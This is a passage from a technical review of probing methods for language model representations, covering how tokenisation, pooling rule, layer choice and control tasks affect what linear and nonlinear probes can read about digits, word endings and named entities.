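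The readout also depends on how the prompt asks for the answer. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three other forms, such as a direct question, while keeping the same facts. In Qwen3-14B, the success rate with J-lens was between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent on the rewritten prompts, compared with 31.5 per cent on the full set of original prompts. They think the model may not consistently form the intermediate concept under the rewritten prompts. This is hard to check because they labelled each prompt with the concept a person would need to answer it, and a model may reach "event horizon" without representing "black hole".

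## Models trained with different tokenisation

When researchers split a word that a model normally receives as one token, as Gong and colleagues did with "airport", the model has to process a combination of tokens it has rarely seen. A model trained on those tokens from the start could learn representations that suit them. Retraining therefore tests how tokenisation affects what a model learns, while splitting words tests how a trained model handles unusual input. Retraining also changes the model's task, because a language model predicts the same kinds of tokens it reads.

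### Addition with whole and split numbers

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) separated these two effects by training small transformers on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. In some models each number in the question was one token, and in others it was three single-digit tokens. They varied the tokenisation of the answer independently, which gave four conditions. They computed the training loss only on the tokens after the equals sign, so the tokenisation of the question did not change what the model had to predict.

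Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models, each with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, using ten random seeds and 18 combinations of training settings per condition. They wrote all the numbers backwards, so the example became 743 + 132 = 875. Carries pass from the units to the tens to the hundreds, so in this order a model can work out each digit of the answer without knowing the later ones.

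They then took the five most accurate checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from each condition and probed the hidden state at the equals sign after every layer. Separate probes predicted the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, and chance accuracy was about 10 per cent. The table gives the average share of correct answers and shows which digits linear probes could read at the last layer.

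| Question | Answer | Correct answers | Readable digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | 100.0% | Units |
| Whole | Split | 98.6% | Units |
| Split | Whole | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3% | All three, but units less well |

Models that output the answer as one token encode all three digits together, while models that output it digit by digit mainly encode the first digit they output. The form of the question made little difference to this pattern.

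If a linear probe can read the units digit of a sum, that is good evidence that the model has combined the two numbers. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5, so the labels cross in the same way as those of the violinists and pianists. No linear probe could read this digit from a representation that just adds one vector for each number.

In the models with split answers, linear probes at the equals sign scored 11 to 12 per cent for the tens digit at the last layer, yet the same models wrote that digit correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. They evidently compute it one step later, after writing the units digit. Someone who probed only at the equals sign might wrongly conclude that the models can't add tens.

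Baeumel and colleagues explain this with the minimal computation hypothesis, which says that models compute what the next token requires and have no direct pressure to compute more. There may still be some indirect pressure, because later positions attend to the equals sign, so the training loss on the tens digit can also change the vector there. The models could have learned to compute every digit early and store the results, but the probes suggest that they did not.

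### Nonlinear and circular probes

Baeumel and colleagues also trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The results mostly matched those of the linear probes, except in the models that received numbers whole and produced split answers. In those models, the nonlinear probes decoded the tens and hundreds digits above chance in the middle two layers but not in the last layer.

Baeumel and colleagues think the probe did part of the addition itself. This is plausible, because the token for a whole number carries its tens and hundreds along with its units. When attention brings that token's vector to the equals sign, a nonlinear probe may get everything it needs to compute the other digits. With split numbers, attention can bring over the units alone, which would explain why the exception appears only with whole-number questions. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the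 model computes part of the later digits in a nonlinear form and then overwrites them.

A third kind of probe tested whether the model arranges digits in a circle, with 0 next to 9, as some networks trained on arithmetic do. It maps the hidden state to a point in the plane, with the target for digit $d$ at

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\Big)$$

and picks the digit whose angle is closest. The circular probes gave broadly the same results, except in the models with whole numbers on both sides, where they failed even though linear probes could read the digits. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these models store the digits in some other arrangement.

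### When the first digit depends on later ones

In ordinary digit order, a model has to account for carries from columns it has not yet reached. In 347 + 285 = 632, for example, the first digit is 6 rather than 5 because the tens carry. Baeumel and colleagues retrained the models with this order and probed four checkpoints per condition. The table gives the last-layer accuracy of linear probes at the equals sign in the models with split answers.

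| Question | Digit order | Second digit written | Third digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Backwards | 11% | 10% |
| Split | Ordinary | 29% | 13% |
| Whole | Backwards | 12% | 18% |
| Whole | Ordinary | 69% | 56% |

Later digits became easier for a linear probe to read when producing the first digit required information about them. The probe and its position were the same for both digit orders, so what a linear probe can read at a token depends partly on what the model must predict next.

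These results also weaken the claim that the form of the input hardly matters. In ordinary order, the second digit was readable 69 per cent of the time with whole-number questions but 29 per cent with split ones. Baeumel and colleagues don't explain this difference.

### The last digit of a number token

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, probed the embeddings of number tokens instead of the hidden state before an answer. They trained transformers of about 300 million parameters on addition, using a tokeniser that gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. They then tested whether linear probes could predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder after division by 10 is the number's last digit.

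The probes were nearly perfect when the models had learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, which can take up three tokens. They stayed near chance when every number and answer fitted into one token. Fu and colleagues explain this by writing the token at position $i$ of a long answer as

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. The model has to learn that 999 is followed by 0, which favours a representation based on remainders. Sums that never exceed 999 create no such pressure.

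The number of tokens may not be the only cause, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. There were only about 500,000 distinct short sums, each repeated roughly 1,000 times during training, and one of the runs never learned to solve new sums.

The result need not conflict with that of Baeumel and colleagues, who found all the digits readable when the answer was one token, because an embedding is a different vector from the hidden state at the equals sign. The studies also partly agree, since the units digit was harder to read linearly when both question and answer used whole numbers.

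Training on web pages, with the same tokeniser and architecture, gave a different result again. A linear probe could read the last digit from the model's embeddings with a score of 85.4, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect (an accuracy of about 87 per cent). When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each document with numbers from other documents, the score fell to 28.8. The text in which a one-token number appears can thus make a property of that number readable, even if arithmetic training alone wouldn't.

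### Word endings in mT5 and ByT5

Evidence from models trained on natural text comes mostly from comparing mT5, which uses subword tokens, with ByT5, which reads text as bytes. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) probed both models for the grammatical number, gender, case and tense of words in 17 languages. They used 43 tasks, each with 2,000 training and 200 test examples. The table gives average accuracy at the last layer.

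| Probe | Vector | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Last token | 82.57% | 82.86% |
| Linear | Last token | 80.37% | 80.61% |
| Nonlinear | Mean of the word's tokens | 75.28% | 76.40% |

The two models scored almost the same under every method, and the choice of pooling affected the scores far more than the choice of model. Mean pooling even scored lower than fastText (77.52 per cent), an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

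Last-token readout may do well here because many languages mark grammar at the end of a word. Both models have bidirectional encoders, so earlier tokens can also have access to the whole word. The last token's advantage may not carry over to names that end in a generic word, such as "Borden Avenue Bridge".

ByT5's scores improved considerably after the embedding layer, and mT5's improved less. This is probably because a byte embedding usually identifies at most one letter, while a subword token can be a whole word ending. ByT5 needed more layers to reach a similar score, so a comparison at an early layer would have favoured mT5.

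The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On Turkish case, mT5 scored 95.57 per cent and ByT5 72.88. Three other scores are so far below chance that they suggest a fault in the data or the probing run. For Hindi nouns, which the study lists as having two cases, the mT5 probe was right only 13 per cent of the time, when guessing should be right about half the time. On two tasks with three classes each, mT5 scored 8.46 per cent for Russian gender and ByT5 scored 9.59 for Russian tense. Without these three tasks, the published scores average 85.9 per cent for mT5 and 84.1 for ByT5, which puts mT5 ahead instead of ByT5. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so neither lead is reliable.

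ByT5 and mT5 differ in several ways besides tokenisation, although tokenisation has been described as the only crucial difference. ByT5 was designed to change as little as possible, but *ByT5* (2021) reports that byte-level models worked best with an encoder three times as deep as the decoder, while mT5's encoder and decoder are equally deep. Both models are pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text, but ByT5 uses a modified version of the task.

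mT5 and ByT5 also distribute their parameters differently. According to *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023), embeddings make up 85 per cent of the parameters in the smallest mT5 but 0.3 per cent in the smallest ByT5, which has wider hidden states to compensate. Similar scores could therefore mean that tokenisation matters little for word endings, or that ByT5's deeper encoder and wider vectors made up for its less convenient tokens.

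### From digits and endings to names

Neither the arithmetic study nor the comparison of mT5 and ByT5 tests a model's ability to combine the tokens of a name and then retrieve something it learned in training. A model has to do this to give the latitude of the Eiffel Tower, because it can't work out the latitude from the letters in "Eiffel Tower". It can, however, calculate 347 + 231 from the digits, and it can often recognise a plural from its spelling.

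The position just before a name is the closest equivalent of the equals sign in arithmetic. If "Calgary" is one token, the model has to predict the whole word there, but if the tokeniser splits it into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the model only has to predict "Cal". The arithmetic results suggest that the city's properties might be easier to read at that position when its name is a single token.

Property probes are usually applied at the last token of a name, where the model must predict what follows, which may be "is in Canada" or just a comma. Facts about the city help predict many continuations, and later positions can retrieve them through attention, as they did with athletes' sports in Pythia. So there is no strong reason to expect that splitting a name into several tokens makes its properties unreadable at the last one.

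Larger models provide some indirect evidence. Baeumel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that large models with multi-digit number tokens develop three separate pathways for digit positions, while those that split numbers into digits develop only one. But those models use the same tokens for input and output, so the finding can't separate the effects of input and output tokenisation.

Other researchers have trained better-matched sets of language models, but mainly to compare their performance. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. One used a byte-pair vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and the other grouped bytes into blocks of four. The byte-pair model correctly answered 16.5 per cent of the questions in a test of factual recall, and the byte model 7.0 per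 cent.

This result is more relevant to entities than evidence about word endings, but the byte model was also worse at predicting text in general and had extra components for encoding and decoding bytes. It also split text into fixed blocks, so the same name could be divided in up to four ways, depending on where it started. Maliyawala and Lisal trained one model of each kind and did not probe either, so the gap in recall does not show whether facts were harder to read from the byte model's hidden states.

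A larger collection, TokSuite, contains 14 models with different tokenisers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) describes them as sharing the same architecture, training data, compute budget and initialisation. Each has about 1 billion non-embedding parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). With the number of tokens fixed, a model sees more text if its tokeniser fits more text into each token.

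No published study appears to have probed matched models like these for semantic properties of named entities. The TokSuite models would make this possible. One could train a location probe on each of two models and compare its errors on cities that tokeniser A keeps whole but tokeniser B splits. Cities that both keep whole would serve as a control for differences in the general quality of the models. If $E$ is the average error in kilometres, the estimated effect of splitting is

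$$\big(E_B^{\text{split by B}} - E_A^{\text{split by B}}\big) - \big(E_B^{\text{whole in both}} - E_A^{\text{whole in both}}\big)$$

Both models would receive the same names, so each city would be its own control for fame. TokSuite also includes three models that share the Llama 3.2 tokeniser and differ only in random seed, so one could compare them to check how large a difference arises by chance.

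## Comparisons of reading position, pooling and layer

The most direct way to compare readouts is to keep the model, the texts and the labels fixed and change only the vector that the probe receives. Such experiments have not found a pooling rule that is best for every property. In generative models, the last token and the mean often score within a few hundredths of each other, and which one scores higher depends on the property and the layer.

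### Pooling the pieces of a word in multilingual encoders

Early work on BERT often represented a word by the vector at its first token, and some researchers reported that other methods made no difference. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) tested this in nine languages with mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Like BERT, both are encoders that attend in both directions, and each covers about 100 languages.

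They compared nine rules on three kinds of task. In the morphological tasks, the probes predict a grammatical feature of a word, such as the case of a noun. In the others, they predict a word's part of speech, or whether it belongs to the name of a person, organisation or location. For attention pooling, a small network learned the weights. The probes had a hidden layer of 50 neurons, so they were not linear. The table gives some of the scores for mBERT at the sixth of its 12 layers, in per cent.

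| Task | First | Last | Mean | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| English part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
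| Korean named entities | 92.8 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| English named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 90.8 |

Across the 14 morphological tasks, the mBERT scores average 72.0 for the first token, 87.0 for the last, 84.8 for the mean, 84.3 for the maximum and 87.5 for attention. The attention network gave its largest weight to the last token for 84 per cent of the words, which again fits languages with grammatical endings. Arabic case is the exception, and Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops the case ending, so a preposition before the noun may be a better clue, and the first token is closest to it.

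Pooling mattered much less for named entities. The first token and the mean both beat the last token in all nine languages and both models, but the first token did so by at most 0.7 points and the mean by at most 1.6.

These gaps are small partly because the tokeniser splits few words. mBERT splits only 14 per cent of English words, and for the rest the first token, the last token and the mean are the same vector. If the gap of 0.2 points on English parts of speech came entirely from split words, it would be about 1.4 points on those words.

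The named-entity task also pools within each word separately. "Eiffel" and "Tower" would each get their own vector and label, so we can't learn from the results how to combine the two vectors.

The meaning of "first token" depends on the tokeniser. XLM-RoBERTa puts a marker at the start of each word, and for 87 per cent of Chinese words this marker is a separate token, so the first-token readout uses a position that contains no text. On Chinese parts of speech, XLM-RoBERTa's first-token readout scored 92.6 per cent and its last-token readout 95.3, while in mBERT both scored 95.3.

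### Why encoders cannot settle the choice for generative models

In an encoder, the hidden state at the first token of a Finnish noun can attend to the noun's ending, but this takes some layers to have an effect. In the lowest layers, a probe on the last token was up to eight times as accurate at predicting Finnish case as a probe on the first, and the gap shrank in higher layers. In a generative model, the attention mask prevents the first token from receiving information about the ending, so more layers can't close the gap.

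An extreme case is the marker that many models place before a whole text. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed the vector at this marker in ModernBERT, an encoder, to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUROC was 0.65 on tweets and 0.70 on Reddit comments, compared with 0.5 for chance. In a generative model, the vector at such a marker is identical for every text, so no probe could beat chance there.

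A comparison of last-token and mean readouts in mBERT, an encoder, is poor evidence about Llama, a generative model. Averaging is more likely to help in an encoder, where every token of a name can reflect the whole name, than in a generative model, where only the last token can. But a generative model also has to predict the next word from the last token's vector, and in late layers this may displace other information. Encoders are trained to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, which doesn't create this pressure.

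### PoolBench

*PoolBench*, by Ayushi Agarwal, an independent researcher, compares 19 pooling rules in three generative models. Its 17 concepts are properties of passages, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging, and most have about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages. The table gives seven rules' average AUROC across the concepts and their average rank among all 19 (lower is better).

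| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 4.7 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.770 | 7.0 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 7.8 |
| One random token | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.765 | 7.9 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.764 | 13.1 |
| Maximum | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 11.6 |
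| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.502 | 13.0 |

Pooling made more difference for concepts of moderate difficulty. On six concepts with average scores between 0.70 and 0.90, including toxicity and film-review sentiment, the hierarchical mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The overall gap was smaller, at 0.016, because the last token did about as well or better on average across the other 11 concepts.

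The hierarchical mean divides a passage into four chunks $C_1, \dots, C_4$ of equal length, averages the hidden states in each chunk, and then averages the four results. If the number of tokens $T$ is divisible by four, this gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{1}{T/4}\sum_{t \in C_k} h_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

which is the ordinary mean. If $T$ is 401, the first three chunks have 101 tokens and the last has 98, so each token in the last chunk gets about 2 per cent more weight than in the ordinary mean. Agarwal writes that the rule gives less weight to tokens at the edges, but by this formula the tokens at the end get slightly more.

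The hierarchical mean and the ordinary mean are almost identical vectors and should score almost the same, so the hierarchical mean's lead of 0.01 is hard to explain. Very short texts might explain part of it, since the last token of a 13-token text would get a quarter of the weight. But only toxicity and deference use short texts, and each would have to improve by about 0.08 to raise the average over 17 concepts by 0.01. The code may compute something other than the published formula. *PoolBench* also lists a second rule with the same formula as the first-token readout but gives it a different score, 0.663, which is another sign of such a mismatch.

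In Agarwal's significance test, two rules differ reliably if their average ranks are at least 8.07 places apart. By the published ranks, the hierarchical mean is the only rule that beats the last token by this much. The ordinary mean is 6.2 places ahead of the last token.

The ranks are also a problem because the first token, a start marker with no information about the passage, has a slightly better average rank than the last token. This can happen because the other rules score far below chance on several concepts, such as 0.39 for causation and 0.41 for hedging, so the first token, which always scores about 0.50, ranks above them on those concepts.

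If the models barely represented these concepts, as Agarwal concludes, the scores should be close to 0.50. A more likely cause is the pairing of the examples. For causation, each negative passage is a copy of a positive one with the causal connectives removed. The two are nearly identical, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe will tend to give the test passage the wrong label. These scores are therefore weak evidence about what the models represent.

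The method used to build the probe direction also affected the results. The main comparison uses the difference between the mean vectors of the positive and negative passages. Averaged over all concepts and pooling rules, this method scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, the leading principal component 0.706, and RepE 0.591. Agarwal points out that the gap between the best and worst of these methods is about nine times the gap between the hierarchical mean and the last token. However, this compares the full range of methods with the gap between just two pooling rules. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.278, while the scores for the difference of means and logistic regression differ by only 0.006. A poor choice of either pooling rule or method can therefore greatly lower a probe's score.

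Most *PoolBench* passages have 300 to 500 tokens, while most names have only a few. A scientific abstract's academic tone can be readable at hundreds of its tokens, which probably explains why probing one random token worked about as well as probing the last. But Pietro Mennea's nationality may be readable only at "nea". *PoolBench* is therefore useful evidence about probing passages, but it doesn't show that averaging is better for entity names.

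### Scoring every token with a direction from the last one

Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker compared reading positions in an appendix to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used three recent generative models and two properties, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a restaurant or shop review. For the last-token readout, they fitted and tested the direction at the last token. For the maximum, they scored every token of the answer or review with a direction fitted at the last token and took the highest score. For the mean, they averaged the hidden states and fitted a new direction to the averages. The table gives the AUROC on held-out texts.

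| Property | Model | Last token | Maximum, last-token direction | Mean, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

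The maximum was significantly worse than the last token in all six cases. This can happen even if the direction works perfectly at the last token. Suppose the last token scores 2 in true answers and 0 in false ones, but a comma scores 5 in both. The maximum is then 5 for any answer with a comma, true or false. The direction was trained only on last tokens, which were never commas, so training did not penalise it for giving commas a high score.

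A direction fitted at the last token thus does not transfer well to scoring all the tokens. Sadeghi and Becker did not fit directions on all token positions, which they note might work better. The result doesn't show that the other tokens lack the information, or that taking the maximum is a bad rule in general. Similarly, in a name like "Eiffel Tower", a probe trained on "Tower" may fail at "iff" because the two positions have different typical vectors, even if the property is readable at "iff".

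The mean had its own direction, so its comparison with the last token is fairer. The mean was worse on truthfulness, significantly so in two of the three models. It was slightly better on sentiment in all three, but no gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. In an answer, a single late word can make the statement false, so truthfulness is plausibly easier to read at the end.

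### Why layer and pooling need a joint comparison

The best readout can also depend on the layer. The invented accuracies below are for one property of four-token names, with a separate probe trained for each of the nine cells.

| Layer | Mean of the name | Last token of the name | Token after the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 16 | 78% | 86% | 73% |
| 28 | 74% | 77% | 81% |

At layer 4, the model has not finished combining the name's tokens, so including the earlier ones in the mean improves the readout. By layer 16, the last token's vector represents the whole name. At layer 28, that vector mostly encodes information about the next word, and attention has copied the property to the token that follows.

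The best readout depends on the layer. At layer 4, the mean leads the last token by 8 points. At layer 16, the last token leads, also by 8 points, and at layer 28 the token after the name does best. A researcher who compared the readouts at only one of these layers would therefore choose one that is not the best at the other two.

Statisticians call this an interaction, and one can measure it as a difference between two differences. If $s(\ell, r)$ is the score at layer $\ell$ with readout $r$, the interaction for the last token and the mean is

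$$\big[s(16, \text{last}) - s(16, \text{mean})\big] - \big[s(4, \text{last}) - s(4, \text{mean})\big] = 8 - (-8) = 16 \text{ points}$$

Here the layer and the readout cannot be chosen separately, as they could be if such differences were all zero. Someone who picks the best readout at layer 4 and then the best layer for that readout will settle on the mean at layer 16, which reaches 78 per cent, 8 points below the best combination.

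A single cell can also be misleading about the effect of tokenisation. Suppose one-token names score 75 per cent at layer 4 and 87 per cent at layer 16. With the last-token readout, four-token names are 13 points behind at layer 4 but one point behind at layer 16. The layer 4 result alone would suggest that splitting a name makes its properties much harder to read out, but in this example the model just needs more layers to combine the tokens.

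The remedy is to report the whole grid. Researchers who also want a single headline score should choose the cell on validation names and report its score on separate test names, because the highest of nine noisy scores is partly due to luck.

Most published studies cover only part of such a grid. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probes every layer but always reads the final piece of a split word. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths with the last-token readout, and the AUROC for a given model and property varied by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the way up. They compared pooling rules only at their main layer, a little below the middle, so we don't know whether the mean would have done better in an early layer.

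*PoolBench* covers three layers per model, but its headline scores come from the layer where the ordinary mean did best. Agarwal chose this layer to avoid favouring the winning rule, but the choice still gives the mean an advantage over the last token, whose best layer may be different. The chosen layers also vary in depth, from layer 16 of 32 in Mistral to layer 31 of 32 in Llama. The last token beat the ordinary mean in Llama and lost to it in the other two models, which could be due to either the model or the depth.

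Agarwal reports that the rankings are stable across layers, with rank correlations between 0.961 and 0.990, but these are calculated over all combinations of concept and rule. The concepts' average scores range from 0.39 to 0.96, while most rules average between 0.74 and 0.78, so the correlations mainly show that the same concepts are easy at every layer. They would remain high even if the best rules changed places from layer to layer. A better check would correlate the rankings of the rules across layers within each concept.

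### Rhetorical questions at every layer

Yao and colleagues compared the mean and the last token at every layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their tweets average 39 tokens and their Reddit paragraphs 59, so both are much shorter than the texts in *PoolBench* but longer than names.

When the direction was the difference between class means, the mean-pooled and last-token readouts scored about the same in early layers, at 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers the last token generally did better, reaching about 0.8. Yao and colleagues suggest that the mean includes the context early on, while the last token accumulates it over several layers. These results show a milder form of the pattern in the invented grid.

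With trained linear classifiers, the last token reached 0.85 to 0.9 on tweets and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and the mean did no better. On Reddit, the mean's scores also varied erratically from layer to layer, though some of this could be noise because the probes had only 384 training examples. Yao and colleagues also reduced every vector to 64 coordinates before training the classifiers. They checked that this had little effect on the difference of means, but a trained classifier might have benefited from the discarded coordinates.

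On tweets, averaging only the last five or ten tokens, or the tokens of the question, sometimes did slightly better in the middle layers than using the last token. On the Reddit data, which was labelled for the same property, these rules were generally less stable and often worse, so a short window is not a safe choice for both datasets.

### Comparisons on words and names

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares readouts for words in eight language models, using the first token, the last token, the mean over the word and the mean over the whole sentence. It places each word in short prompts, such as "This is a" followed by the word, and measures how well two groupings of the words agree. The paper recommends the mean over the word because it gave the most consistent results across models and prompts. However, the most consistent readout may not be the most accurate, and agreement between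 groupings is not the score of a trained probe.

The evidence from generative models is mixed for names. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* reports that, in Phi-2, averaging made it easier to recover a name but harder to read a landmark's country.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues, instead tests whether five generative models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, represent mentions of the same entity with similar vectors. It uses about 165,000 sentences that mention 7,877 entities. Some entities share a name, such as the city and the university both called "Oxford", and some have several names, such as the rugby team known as "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori".

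The last token and the mean of a name's tokens gave nearly identical trends. The main exception was the embedding layer of Llama-2-7B, where the mean was better at matching different names of one entity. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to the mean containing more information about spelling.

Two features of the method may have hidden a difference in later layers. Sakata and colleagues repeated each sentence and read the name in the second copy, so even its earlier tokens could attend to the complete name in the first copy, much as in an encoder. They also used the entity labels to reduce each vector to 20 coordinates chosen to separate the entities, which could remove much of the noise that makes one readout worse than another. The near-tie is reasonable evidence for this set-up, but it may not hold when the name appears only once.

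The choice of layer had a large effect even when the reading position was fixed at the last token. On ambiguous names, such as "Georgia" for the country or the state, the score for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.38 at the embeddings to 0.87 at layer 8, and was highest at the final layer, at 0.88. On entities with several names, such as the team called both "NZ Maori" and "Māori All Blacks", it peaked at 0.82 in layer 7 and fell to 0.64 at the final layer, lower than at any other layer except the first two. Choosing the layer by its score on ambiguous names would therefore give a score well below the peak on entities with several names.

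## Control experiments: what else can produce a probe score

A probe can predict a property of held-out names even if the model has not computed that property. For example, if "whale shark" is in the training set and "tiger shark" is in the test set, a last-token probe can predict that the tiger shark lives in water from the shared word "shark" alone. The table lists this and other causes of misleading scores, with a control for each.

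| Source of the score | Example for "lives in water" | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared token | Training and test names both end in "shark" | Keep each final token in only one set |
| Frequency | The sea animals are famous and the land animals obscure | Compare names of similar frequency |
| Name length | The land animals have longer names | Compare names with equal numbers of tokens |
| Entity type | Nearly all the sea animals are fish | Leave whales out of training, then test on them |
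| Memorisation | A large probe can fit arbitrary labels | Train the same probe on random labels |
| Choice of readout | The researcher reports the best of many layers and pooling rules | Choose on validation names, then score on test names |

Choosing the best of many readouts can produce an above-chance score even when none of them can read the property. Suppose a researcher tests for such a yes-or-no property at 32 layers, with three pooling rules each, on 200 test names. Each of the 96 probes has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If their errors were independent, the best one would score about 59 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the real inflation should be smaller, but no published study appears to have measured it for entity probes.

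### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check for memorisation. A control task uses the same words and labels as the real task, but gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "cat" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

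Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model, with 45 part-of-speech labels and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random labels. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation as a source of accuracy.

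Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relied more on word identity in the first layer, where words are easier to recognise. A probe trained on names could likewise rely more on token identity in early layers, where a name's tokens are easiest to recover.

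### Adapting control tasks to names

Word-level control tasks work because the same words appear in training and test sentences. In most entity datasets each name appears only once, so if each full name is given a random label, a probe cannot predict the labels of held-out names better than chance. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus chance.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used a control of this general kind for geographic probes. It shuffled the labels among the places, trained the probe on the shuffled data, and averaged the results of ten runs. For numerical properties it replaced selectivity with the proportional reduction in error:

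$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If a probe's average error is 400 km on the real task and 1,600 km on the shuffled one, the reduction is 0.75. This scale is helpful, but it can't show whether the original probe relied on the shared word "shark", because shuffling breaks every link between names and labels, not just the one between "shark" and water.

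A probe that reads only the word "shark" could have high selectivity if the control gives every full name its own random label. For names, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

A better control gives one random label to each final token, so that all names ending in "shark" get the same one. This measures how much a probe can gain by memorising endings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position.

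One control in that paper gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the success rate there the same. At the main layers, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the probes must have detected more than position.

One control for names is to shuffle the real labels among all names with the same final token. This keeps the share of sea animals among names ending in "lion", but breaks the link between "sea lion" and water. A probe that beats this control must distinguish names with the same ending.

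### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against preferring simple or selective probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

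Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the vector, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average loss of a probe $q$. Since $H_q(T \mid R)$ can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, one should use the best probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a representation that encodes the property and a probe that has learned the task.

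They also ask why a probe should be bad at memorisation, when people memorise much of what they know about words. A lookup table is the best solution to a control task, so selectivity penalises probes that can act as one.

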